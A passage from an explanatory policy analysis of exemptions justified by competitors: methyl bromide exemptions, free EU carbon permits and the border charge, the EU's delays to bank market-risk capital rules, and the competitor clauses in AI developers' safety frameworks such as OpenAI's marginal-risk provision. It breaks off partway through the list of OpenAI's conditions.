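Mexico reached its own deadline in 2015 and received 85 tonnes for that year and the next, and none after that. Canada was the last rich country with an exemption. It received 2.85 tonnes for 2025, for young strawberry plants on Prince Edward Island, and that June its pesticide regulator cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). No country applied for an exemption in 2026.

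### Delay, or the price of keeping the United States in

Gareau argues that the exemptions delayed the ban by years to protect the market share of a few American growers. The committee had reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses, and in 2003 that they were viable for strawberries and tomatoes. The United States responded with site-specific field studies and economic research that the California Strawberry Commission had helped fund. Methyl bromide producers sat on the committee and had no substitutes to sell, whereas the big CFC producers had stood to profit from replacing CFCs.

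Decanio and Norman (2005), in *Economics of the "Critical Use" of Methyl Bromide Under the Montreal Protocol*, disputed the cost estimates in the applications. They calculated that market effects would make growers' losses smaller than governments had claimed, and concluded that the phase-out could proceed with considerably fewer exemptions. Losses can be smaller if a shortage raises prices. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every grower loses a tenth of their crop without the gas. A grower who expects the price to stay the same will predict a 10 per cent fall in revenue. But if the shortage raises the price by 6 per cent, revenue falls by only about 5 per cent (0.9 × 1.06 ≈ 0.95). If Mexican farms fill the gap instead, the price doesn't rise and the loss is the full 10 per cent. The economic case for an exemption thus depends on how easily rivals can expand, whether or not they use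 the pesticide themselves.

Florida's later record partly supports the growers. The University of Florida's agricultural institute, UF/IFAS, reports that the state's tomato yields fell from about 40,000 pounds an acre in 2000 to 28,788 in 2015, and names the ban as one of the main reasons. By 2021 Mexico had three times the American industry's share of the United States tomato market, according to Vegetable Growers News (2021). But Mexican growers had lost their own exemption after 2016, so continued access to methyl bromide can't explain why they still led. Cheaper labour and Mexican subsidies are likelier causes, and an exemption from the ban would not have removed either.

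California's strawberry growers did better than the EPA had expected. Wolverton's *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions* compared the agency's forecasts for 2006 to 2010 with what happened. Growers in the main strawberry districts appear to have given up methyl bromide without large losses of output, although state limits on some substitutes slowed the change.

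European Union growers had the same deadline as the Americans and competed with Moroccan and Turkish farms that had until 2015. Yet the Union's exemptions fell from 4,393 tonnes to zero in four years, while the American ones lasted twelve. Differences in soil, pests and approved substitutes may explain some of that eight-year gap, but probably not all of it.

The argument against the critics is that a strict ban might have driven the United States out of the treaty. Its delegation told the deadlocked 2003 meeting that refusing the exemption could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that made international co-operation possible. Gareau reads this as a threat to withdraw, though the sentence doesn't mention leaving. There was real opposition at home. In the 1990s, some members of Congress had sponsored bills to weaken or abolish controls on ozone-depleting chemicals.

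If the threat to withdraw was real, the exemption was probably justified. At the rate NRDC's expert estimated, 41,900 tonnes would cause about 55 deaths, while a collapse of the treaty could have caused far more. But the United States had already stopped making CFCs for most purposes under its own law, and withdrawal would have hurt American chemical exporters because the Protocol bars members from trading controlled chemicals with non-members.

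The later bargaining also makes the threat look less credible. For 2008, 2012 and 2013 the members approved about a sixth less than the United States had asked for, and it stayed in the treaty. They could probably have cut faster after approving the first exemption. It is harder to know whether they could have refused that exemption outright in 2004, because nobody tried. Because approvals expired, the members could at least bargain for cuts each year.

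### The exemption without a cap

Many countries require exporters to fumigate logs, grain or fruit so that pests don't arrive with the cargo. The Protocol exempts methyl bromide used for this purpose, under the category of quarantine and pre-shipment use. Quarantine treatments target pests that the importing country is trying to keep out, and pre-shipment treatments meet its general requirements for clean cargo. A government doesn't need to apply to the other members or show that it lacks a substitute, and the exemption has no expiry date.

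Consumption under this exemption stayed at about 10,000 tonnes a year for over 25 years, according to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO). TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) puts it at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, with India and the United States each using between 1,600 and 1,710 tonnes. For pre-shipment treatments, TEAP considers several alternatives safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective.

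The exemption also gives governments a reason to classify a use as quarantine. The United States is the only country that classifies soil fumigation at plant nurseries as quarantine, and TEAP reported in 2009 that the practice used up to 1,476 tonnes. Other countries treated it as an ordinary use and phased it out. Canada's strawberry nursery had to justify its last 2.85 tonnes to the other members.

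New Zealand cut its quarantine and pre-shipment use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, although the Protocol's limits do not cover that use. It tightened exposure limits, and exporters switched to other treatments, stripped the bark from logs or captured the gas after use. Some of the fumigation moved to India, where it takes place when the ships arrive.

Atmospheric methyl bromide fell for two decades as countries gave up the controlled uses, but since 2019 the decline has slowed or stopped. TEAP expects little further progress unless governments reduce the 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes that escape each year, mainly from quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation.

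## Free carbon permits for exposed industries in the European Union

In its carbon market, the European Union (EU) gives industries with foreign rivals free permits to emit carbon dioxide (CO2), while other polluters must buy theirs. This costs governments a lot of money, but it doesn't raise the limit on emissions because the EU doesn't increase the total number of permits. Exemptions from the methyl bromide ban, by contrast, let some growers release gas that others could not. In January 2026 the EU began replacing some of the free permits with a charge on imports, and several governments and industries are already trying to slow the change.

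### Buying permits and getting them free

The EU Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, caps emissions from power stations, factories and flights within Europe. The cap falls every year. Companies must hand over one permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit, and can buy permits at government auctions or from one another. A firm therefore has a reason to cut emissions whenever cutting a tonne costs less than a permit, and it can sell any permits left over.

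At first, governments gave away nearly all the permits. Power companies still raised their prices, because they could have sold any permit they used, and they made large windfall profits. Since 2013 most power stations have had to buy their permits. Steelworks and cement plants have continued to get free ones, on the argument that they can't raise prices without losing customers to foreign firms that pay nothing for carbon.

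A plant's allocation of free permits is its output multiplied by a benchmark, which is the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest tenth of plants. Sectors at risk of carbon leakage get the full amount, while others got 80 per cent of it in 2013, falling to 30 per cent in 2020.

A hypothetical cement plant makes a million tonnes a year and emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of product. The benchmark is 0.7 tonnes, and a permit costs €75. The plant needs 800,000 permits, gets 700,000 free and buys the rest for €7.5 million. Without free permits, it would pay €60 million. Cutting its emissions to the benchmark saves it €7.5 million with or without free permits, so it has just as much reason to become cleaner.

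But the plant has much less reason to make less cement. If it cuts output by a fifth, it needs 160,000 fewer permits but also loses 140,000 free ones, so it saves €1.5 million instead of €12 million. This keeps production in Europe, as intended, but it also keeps cement cheap, so builders have little reason to use less of it or switch to timber.

### The tests for carbon leakage

The 2009 amendments to the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003) counted a sector as exposed if it met any one of these tests:

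1. Carbon costs came to at least 5 per cent of the sector's gross value added (roughly, its sales minus what it pays suppliers), and its trade intensity was above 10 per cent.
2. Carbon costs came to at least 30 per cent of gross value added.
3. Trade intensity was above 30 per cent.

Trade intensity is a sector's imports from and exports to countries outside the EU, divided by its turnover plus those imports. The European Commission could also add borderline sectors after looking at their profit margins and how far they could cut emissions.

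The cost tests used an assumed permit price of €30 (European Commission, *Impact Assessment*, 2009). Industry groups wanted the Commission to count costs as if firms had to buy every permit, while some environmental groups objected that the law would never require firms to do so. When the Commission drew up the next list in 2014, permits were trading at about €6, but it kept the €30 assumption because it expected the price to rise (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 27 October 2014*).

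For the period from 2021, the European Union replaced the three tests with one indicator:

indicator = trade intensity × emission intensity

Emission intensity is the CO2 from a sector's factories and from the electricity they use, in kilograms per euro of gross value added. A sector qualifies if its emission intensity multiplied by its trade intensity with countries outside the European Economic Area is above 0.2. If the result is between 0.15 and 0.2, the Commission can add the sector after a closer assessment. Sectors that don't qualify get free permits for 30 per cent of the benchmark amount, falling to zero by 2030.

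The European Commission's *EU ETS phase 4 Preliminary Carbon Leakage List* (2018) gives cement a trade intensity of 10.1 per cent and an emission intensity of 24.221. Its indicator, the product of the two, was about 2.45, twelve times the threshold. Cement is so carbon-intensive that it would pass with a trade intensity of just 1 per cent, so a sector can count as exposed to foreign competition even if it faces very little.

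Carmaking had a trade intensity of 41.4 per cent, which would have been enough on its own to qualify under the 2009 rules. But its emission intensity was only 0.077, so its indicator was 0.032, too low to qualify. At €30 a tonne, buying every permit would have cost carmakers about 0.2 per cent of their value added and cement makers about 73 per cent.

Neither version of the test measures whether foreign rivals face lighter rules, although the 2009 law required the Commission to take account of countries that had firmly committed to comparable cuts, where it had the data. The indicator used since 2021 treats trade with a country that has a carbon price the same as trade with one that has none. A sector can therefore keep qualifying after its main rivals have adopted similar rules, which makes the test a weak basis for a competitive-disadvantage exemption.

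### Who qualified and what it was worth

The list for 2021 to 2030 covers 63 sectors and subsectors, which produce about 94 per cent of the industrial emissions in the system, according to the European Commission's *Carbon leakage*. The exemption is therefore the normal treatment for heavy industry.

Governments gave away more than 6 billion permits between 2013 and 2020, or 43 per cent of the total, according to Carbon Market Watch's *EU carbon market report underlines the need to end pollution handouts* (2020). At €10 each, a cautious average for those years, they were worth €60 billion. The annual value has since risen with the price. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that companies buy about 57 per cent of permits at auction and that these auctions raised about €43 billion in 2025. The free 43 per cent would have been worth about €32 billion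 at the same price.

Governments also compensate some industries for the carbon costs that power companies add to their electricity bills. Fifteen countries paid €6.9 billion for this in 2025, according to SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025*.

### Did the firms need the relief?

Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner (2014) tried to find out which firms would leave because of carbon pricing. In 2009 their team interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Britain. They asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production abroad or close, and scored the answers from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete closure or relocation), with 3 meaning a loss of at least a tenth of production or jobs. The average score was close to 2. They also asked how the answer would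 change if the firm got free permits for 80 per cent of its emissions.

The second question mattered most, because free permits are wasted on firms that would stay or leave regardless. Martin and colleagues calculated that the EU could have more than halved the total risk of job losses by giving the same number of permits to different firms. In a companion paper, they found that carbon intensity strongly predicted managers' answers but overall trade intensity did not, although most sectors had qualified for free permits on the basis of trade.

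Managers had a reason to exaggerate the risk that they would relocate, so the low scores probably don't understate it. But they were predicting how they would respond to a carbon price that few of them had yet paid. The rule change for 2021 fits the findings, since a sector can no longer qualify on trade alone. It removed carmakers but few of the largest recipients, because the biggest emitters pass both the old and new tests.

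The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020) criticised the relief on similar grounds. The auditors found that governments still gave away more than 40 per cent of permits, with little targeting, although the law treats free permits as a temporary exception to auctioning. They thought the relief should go to the sectors least able to pass costs on to customers, which a measure based on trade and emissions identifies only roughly. Governments received €42 billion from auctions between 2012 and mid-2019 and, according to the auditors, would have received significantly more if industry had bought more of its permits.

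### Looking for leakage after the fact

Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage by comparing European manufacturers' trade in 2004, before the carbon market began, with their trade in 2007 and 2011. They measured both the value of the goods and the carbon emitted in making them. If the market had caused leakage, sectors with higher carbon costs should have imported more or exported less. Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence of this.

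Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) studied multinational companies, which can move production abroad more easily because they already have factories there. Using the emissions that 1,122 companies reported by region between 2007 and 2014, they found that the 261 companies with plants in the carbon market did not shift emissions from Europe to the rest of the world, even to countries with lax climate policies. Jonathan Colmer, Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls and Ulrich Wagner (2025) found that regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent compared with similar unregulated firms, with no detectable loss of output and no sign that they had outsourced carbon-intensive production.

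The main contrary evidence comes from Italy. Simone Borghesi, Chiara Franco and Giovanni Marin (2020) found that the carbon market had little effect on whether Italian firms opened new foreign subsidiaries, but that firms expanded production at those they already had, especially in heavily traded sectors.

One industry reply to the mostly negative findings is that there was little leakage because the free permits worked. This is difficult to test because nearly every exposed firm got them. *Review of the EU ETS Literature* (2024), a survey of 250 publications, also notes weaknesses in the methods researchers have used to study free allocation.

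The free permits were probably not the main reason production stayed in Europe. The managers whom Martin and colleagues interviewed mostly expected to stay even without them. And until 2013 a plant's free permits depended mainly on its past emissions, so a firm could usually cut production in Europe, supply its customers from abroad and keep the permits as long as the plant stayed open. Permits given out this way discourage closure but do little to stop firms from gradually moving production.

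Industry's other reply, that permits were too cheap to drive companies out, is stronger. Permits rarely cost more than €30 in the years these studies cover, and for long periods cost less than €10. The price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. The next table shows what share of its value added each sector would pay if it bought permits for all its emissions, including those from electricity, and could not raise its prices. It uses the Commission's figures for 2013 to 2015.

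| Sector | At €6 a tonne | At €75 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Cement | 15% | 182% |
| Iron and steel | 5% | 62% |
| Motor vehicles | 0.05% | 0.6% |

Either price would barely affect carmakers. Cement makers could not absorb the higher one, so they would have to raise their prices, cut their emissions sharply or close. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that most of the listed sectors needed free permits, but they provide little evidence of how cement and steel makers would respond to paying today's price in full.

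### A charge on imports

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which took full effect on 1 January 2026, is meant to let the EU charge its own producers in full for their emissions without driving production abroad. It covers imports of iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. Importers must buy certificates for the CO2 emitted in making the goods, at a price linked to that of EU permits, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The EU is holding imports to its own standard, as the Bern countries did when they banned imports of white phosphorus matches.

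Customs officers could test a match for phosphorus, but they can't tell from a steel bar how much carbon was emitted in making it. Importers therefore need verified emissions figures from the foreign factory or must use default values set by the Commission. A foreign company can avoid the carbon border charge by sending Europe the output of its cleanest plant and selling the rest elsewhere, which is known as resource shuffling and cuts no emissions. It can also avoid the charge by making the steel into washing machines before shipping it.

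The charge doesn't help European firms that sell abroad, just as the match treaty didn't help its members' firms in markets such as Shanghai. A German steelmaker competing in Turkey will have to pay for its permits, while its rivals there may pay nothing. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a temporary fund to refund part of the carbon cost of such exports.

European producers would be protected twice if they kept all their free permits while importers paid the full carbon charge. The EU is therefore withdrawing the permits as it phases in the charge. Importers get a discount that matches the permits European firms still receive. The middle column of the next table shows the schedule in the directive, as consolidated by the European Union (2024). The last column is a calculation of what would remain if the EU restored 15 per cent of the withdrawn permits from 2028, as the Commission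 proposed in July 2026.

| Year | Free permits left under current law | With 15% of the cut restored |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2027 | 95% | 95% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 80.9% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| 2031 | 39% | 48.2% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2033 | 14% | 26.9% |
| 2034 | 0 | 15% |

Under current law, the cement plant in the earlier example would pay €8.8 million for permits in 2026, €33 million in 2030 and €60 million in 2034, if neither its emissions nor the permit price changed. In 2030 an importer of equally dirty cement would also pay €33 a tonne.

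The withdrawal applies only to goods covered by the import charge, whose makers received about 54 per cent of free permits between 2021 and 2025. Refineries, paper mills, glassworks and most chemical plants keep their free permits. The EU puts the withdrawn permits, about 211 million by 2030, into its Innovation Fund. The fund pays for low-carbon technology, so some of their value returns to industry as grants.

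### The pressure to delay

In early 2026, Italy called for the EU to suspend its whole carbon market. In March it joined nine other countries, including Hungary and Poland, in a letter calling the market an "existential risk" to key industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission not to severely weaken it.

The Commission's proposal of 17 July gave the critics part of what they wanted. According to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026), free permits for goods covered by the import charge would end in 2038 instead of 2034, and other exposed industries would get them until 2040. The overall cap would also fall more slowly after 2030, which matters more for the climate than how many permits are free. WWF, an environmental group, estimates that the changes would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions.

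In return, from 2031 companies would get 80 per cent of their free permits only after regulators approved their plans to invest in cutting emissions, and the other 20 per cent only if they achieved the cuts. A company that moved production out of the EU would have to give permits back. These conditions would tie the exemption more closely to its purpose of keeping production in the EU, since until now firms have received free permits without promising to stay.

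Heavy industry opposes the conditions. In a joint statement in November, reported in SteelOrbis' *European energy-intensive industries seek stronger carbon leakage protection under EU ETS*, industry groups asked for free permits without any duty to invest. They also wanted the EU to withdraw permits only if the import charge proved effective, including in export markets. That would replace a fixed timetable with another rule that depends on competitors, and the condition would be hard to meet because the charge does nothing for exports.

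In July the Commission proposed giving industry about 80 million extra free permits for 2026 to 2030 by easing the benchmarks for heat and fuel. Governments and the European Parliament raised this to about 121 million in a provisional deal on 12 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). At €75 each, the extra permits would be worth about €9 billion. They equal more than half of the 211 million free permits that the import charge is due to remove over the same years, though they don't all go to the firms losing permits.

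On 1 December negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the import charge, from 2028, to 417 products made largely from the materials it already covers, and to act against resource shuffling (The Brussels Times, *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*). They also agreed to let the Commission temporarily exempt goods if unforeseen events severely harmed the EU market or if prices stayed high. European manufacturers that buy steel or aluminium, and farmers who buy fertiliser, could use this provision to seek relief from the charge that protects their suppliers.

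The withdrawal of free permits is going ahead as planned so far, but it has barely begun. The first cut, of 2.5 per cent, took effect in 2026, and the schedule to 2034 remains law. The cuts that would seriously hurt firms come in 2029 and 2030, and the EU is already considering softening them. Environment ministers are due to discuss the July proposal from 11 December, and the Parliament plans to vote in the middle of the month, according to Báo Tin tức's *EU tiến gần thỏa thuận cải tổ thị trường carbon*. Both aim for a final deal in early 2027. The Irish government, which is chairing the talks among member states, has suggested exempting the roughly 30 per cent of firms with the smallest allocations from the duty to invest.

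## Bank capital rules: postponing a standard because others have

The European Union's test for free carbon permits ignores whether foreign rivals face lighter rules, but a clause in its banking law depends almost entirely on that. Article 461a of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which the EU rewrote in 2024, requires the Commission to compare Europe's capital rules for trading risk with those of other countries. If they differ significantly, the Commission can postpone or soften the European rules. It has postponed them twice, from January 2025 to January 2027, which used up the two years the article allows. In June 2026 it adopted relief meant to spare banks any increase in required capital from these rules until the end of 2029.

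### Why banks must hold capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders rather than to its depositors and other lenders. A bank that lends €100, using €95 of borrowed money and €5 of capital, can lose €4 and still repay everyone. If it loses €6, the shareholders lose their €5, and depositors, other banks or taxpayers bear the remaining €1. Shareholders tend to prefer less capital, because a profit of €1 is a return of 20 per cent on €5 but about 10 per cent on €10. Governments therefore set a minimum, which rises with how risky the bank's assets are.

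Banks measure that risk with a standard formula or, if their supervisor agrees, with their own internal models. The models produce lower requirements on average, as the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) acknowledges.

The common minimum comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central banks and supervisors founded in 1974 and which now has members from 28 jurisdictions. Its first capital accord, in 1988, aimed to make banks sounder and to reduce competitive inequality between banks from different countries. American and British regulators had worried that Japanese banks with little capital were taking business from their own. Regulators later cited competitive inequality as a reason to delay a standard.

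The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision can't make anyone comply with its standards. Its members promise to write them into their own law, and it checks whether they have done so. Its *Assessment of Basel III regulations*, which used data from nine EU member states, graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" in December 2014, partly because the EU excused banks from holding capital against one of the risks in their derivatives contracts with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption after the assessment.

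The rules cover market risk, the risk that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank holds for trading will lose value. In the 2008 financial crisis, banks had too little capital to absorb such losses. The Committee adopted a replacement standard, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), in 2016 and revised it in 2019. It estimated that the revised version would raise market-risk requirements by about 22 per cent on average. Market risk made up only about 5 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets, so total capital requirements would rise by roughly 1 per cent, though by much more for a bank that mostly trades.

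### What Article 461a allows

The 2019 version of the article, which Better Regulation reproduces, let the Commission make technical adjustments in response to developments in international standards but had no test involving competitors. The 2024 amendment added one because, as the European Commission (2024) explained, banks in wholesale markets can easily sell their products across borders.

The Commission must now monitor how other countries apply the international standard, including how much capital their rules require and when they take effect. It can act "where significant differences in such implementation are observed". The article doesn't define "significant", and the Commission doesn't have to show that any European bank has lost business. The Commission itself decides whether differences are significant, although the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member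 states, can veto the resulting measure.

The Commission can then do two things:

- postpone the requirements for up to two years;
- grant relief for up to three years, or until permanent legislation replaces it. The relief can simplify the calculations or multiply the requirement for particular risks by a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

Relief has to be necessary to preserve a level playing field and offset the differences, but this condition does not apply to postponement. The article sets strict time limits but hardly limits how far relief can reduce capital requirements, since a multiplier of zero would remove the requirement for a particular risk altogether.

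Article 461a can also lead from temporary to permanent change. Once the Commission has used the power, it must, "where appropriate", propose legislation to preserve the level playing field "in a more permanent manner". A methyl bromide exemption, by contrast, lapsed unless the members approved another.

### How the dates moved

The Basel members first agreed to apply the market-risk standard from January 2022, then moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU chose January 2025, so it was already two years late before it used Article 461a.

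| Decision | Who made it | Start date chosen |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United States (proposal) | July 2025 |
| September 2023 | Britain | July 2025 |
| July 2024 | EU | January 2026 |
| September 2024 | Britain | January 2026 |
| January 2025 | Britain | January 2027 |
| June 2025 | EU | January 2027 |
| July 2025 | Britain (proposal, internal models only) | January 2028 |
| March 2026 | United States (new proposal) | none |
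| June 2026 | EU | January 2027, with relief to the end of 2029 |

The American proposal covered all the remaining parts of the Basel package, and the regulators estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by 16 per cent. The banks campaigned publicly against it, complaining among other things that it was stricter than the European and British versions. In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress to expect broad and material changes. That September Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a version that would raise requirements for the eight largest banks by 9 per cent. The regulators never issued this version, and after the change of administration they started again.

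The European Banking Federation urged the European Commission to use Article 461a to delay the market risk rules by two years or apply scaling factors. In July 2024 the Commission proposed a one-year delay. *Commission proposes to postpone by one year the market risk prudential requirements* describes the delay as a way to protect internationally active banks and allow time to assess what other countries would do. Canada and Japan had already implemented the standard, but the United States, which the Commission regarded as the most important case, had not.

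Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has no equivalent of Article 461a, but since 2023 it has had a general duty to consider the competitiveness of the British economy. In January 2025 it postponed the whole package to 2027, citing uncertainty about American timing along with competitiveness and growth. It had estimated that the package would raise large British banks' capital requirements by less than 1 per cent, so the size of the burden evidently didn't decide the matter.

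In June 2025 the EU postponed the standard for the second time in twelve months, matching the British date. The recitals to the postponement, which Europalov reproduces, refer to delays in jurisdictions with many internationally active banks. Announcing it, Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, said that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom", according to EUbusiness' *Basel III market risk prudential requirements postponed*.

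These delays were public, so no regulator was acting on the kind of false alarm that could break the agreement between the two firms in the earlier example. The Basel Committee publishes its members' progress. In May 2024 the governors and supervisors who oversee it reported that about a third of members had put all or most of the final standards into force, and that two-thirds planned to do so by the end of the year. A year later they unanimously repeated that everyone should implement the standards in full and as soon as possible. Neither statement changed the American timetable. Regulators knew from accurate monitoring that the others were late, and they used that lateness to justify their own postponements.

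### Relief in place of delay

American regulators published their new proposal on 19 March 2026. It set no start date for the market risk rules and departed from the Basel text. The European Commission could not postpone its own rules again, so on 4 June it used its other power under Article 461a, to adjust them temporarily, as its *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes. The rules would start in January 2027, with adjustments for three years. Parliament and the Council had three months to object and could extend that period by another three.

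Many of the adjustments copy or anticipate choices made abroad. The memorandum and recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) cite other jurisdictions for almost every measure. Under the Basel standard, for example, a trading desk can use an internal model only if the model's results stay close to those of the bank's own pricing systems. Desks that fail this test must use the standard formula. Other countries had made the test non-binding, at least for a time, so the EU will do the same until the end of 2029.

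The Commission also went a little beyond the wording of its power. Article 461a refers to differences the Commission has observed, but the Commission wrote that it was addressing deviations it had identified or that were "extremely likely". It lowered the capital banks need against their holdings of EU carbon permits partly because discussions with foreign regulators suggested those regulators "might" do something similar. Independent research also supported the change, so it may be sensible, but acting on predicted differences is a much looser standard than acting on observed ones.

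The most important adjustment is an optional multiplier for banks that would otherwise need more capital. Every three months, such a bank calculates its requirement under both the old and new rules and scales the new figure down to the old one. In a hypothetical example, two banks each need €100 million for market risk under the old rules. After the other adjustments, the new rules require €130 million from the first and €90 million from the second. The first bank applies a multiplier of about 0.77 and still holds €100 million. The second does not need the multiplier and holds €90 million.

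| | Old rules | New rules | New rules with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Second bank | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 200 | 220 | 190 |

Each bank in effect holds the lower of the two amounts, so the total across banks can fall below what either set of rules would have required. However, a bank that stops using the multiplier can't resume, and it has to keep reporting its requirement under the old rules. Still, a standard that the Committee designed to raise capital could lower it for three years. The regulation's text is in force but its main purpose is suspended, so Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, had reason to headline Avcioglu's report (2026) *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*.

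### Did the clause spread the delay or contain it?

The first evidence for contagion is in the table of dates. Three times, one jurisdiction chose a start date that another had recently picked. Britain matched the United States in 2023 and the EU in 2024, and the EU matched Britain in 2025. The matches don't prove that one choice caused another, since the EU and Britain were both watching Washington. But watching Washington is itself a form of contagion, in which the least committed member sets the pace for the rest. The American banks, for their part, had complained that the rules at home were stricter than Europe's.

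Delay also made the standard more expensive to adopt. To include a risk in its internal model, a bank needs a minimum number of real prices for it. The Commission expected data companies to pool prices to help banks meet that minimum, but those services remained limited because major jurisdictions were late and few banks used the new models. Banks had to treat more risks as impossible to model, which requires extra capital, and the Commission cited this burden as a reason to relax the data requirement. Adopting the standard is therefore more expensive for a country that goes first than it would be if everyone moved together. This is a better argument for exemptions than the usual complaint about lost sales, because it holds even if rivals are lax only temporarily.

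Regulators without such a clause behaved the same way, which is the strongest evidence that the clause didn't cause the delay. Britain ended up with the same 2027 date for the standard formula and a later one for internal models. Canada had applied the market-risk standard since early 2024, but in February 2025 it stopped raising its output floor because it was uncertain what other countries would do. The floor limits how far a bank's internal models can reduce its requirements below the standard formula. Without Article 461a, the EU would probably have passed a short amending law to the same effect, as it often does when a deadline becomes awkward.

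It is harder to say whether the clause saved the standard. The EU applied the rest of the package from January 2025, though with long transitional periods. The Commission had estimated in 2021 that the full package would raise capital requirements by 6.4 to 8.4 per cent in the long run, so the EU went ahead with most of the increase and postponed the part where its banks compete most directly with American ones. The clause covered only market risk, which may have made the rest easier to accept. But no one has shown that Parliament or the member states would have rejected the market-risk rules without it, and the regulation's preamble stresses faithful implementation as much as competitiveness.

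The time limit made a difference. In the 1920s, France's ratification of the eight-hour convention could wait indefinitely for Britain and Germany. The Commission used its last postponement in June 2025, and European banks have to start using the new calculations in January 2027 even if the United States never sets a date. The European Banking Authority (2026) published guidance in August on how to apply them. But the limit applied separately to postponement and relief, so the Commission could use up one and then turn to the other. Together they put off the full effect of the rules for five years, from January 2025 to the end of 2029.

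The permanent rules are likely to matter more than the temporary ones. In May, Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission wanted lasting changes to keep a level playing field with the United States. By November, risk managers were discussing a "US-inspired" reform, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). The Commission may yet keep some of the original standard. On 3 December, Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* that the Commission would probably drop a discount on the standard formula, while dealers pressed for a new way to recognise that losses in different markets can offset one another.

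The reasoning has also spread beyond market risk to the output floor. In *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026), published in July, the European Commission noted that some jurisdictions had removed the floor altogether, and promised proposals on Europe's own. Europe's floor is 55 per cent of the standard calculation in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. Article 461a gives the Commission no power over it, so any change needs ordinary legislation. Berrigan (2026), the Commission's director-general for financial services, has promised the proposals for the first quarter of 2027.

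## Competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks

Several AI companies have included exemptions like the one in the European Union's banking law in their own safety rules. However, each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct exempts it from a safeguard, and no parliament can veto the decision.

A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the London non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations that had one by October 2025. It found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, openly or by implication, when judging the risk of their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

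OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and even during development for a Critical one. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, and protecting the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

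### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a comparison case, called the baseline. Companies use it because it is easier to estimate than the total risk, since catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence on how likely a model is to cause one. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 people who try to make a biological weapon would succeed without any AI model. Models from two years ago would raise that number to 20, and a rival's new model, which has no safeguards, would raise it to 90. A company's own new model, released without safeguards, would raise it to 100.

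| Baseline | Successes at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 10 | 90 |
| Models of two years ago | 20 | 80 |
| The rival's model | 90 | 10 |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row. The first two baselines are fixed, but the third rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model, so a company can make the same model look safer by waiting.

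OpenAI uses both kinds. Its High threshold in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and its High threshold for AI research compares a model with how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024. Rivals' releases can't change whether a model crosses either threshold, but they can change which safeguards it then needs.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, had no competitor clause. The second, of April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on four conditions:

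- it must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this;
- it must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it must announce the change publicly;
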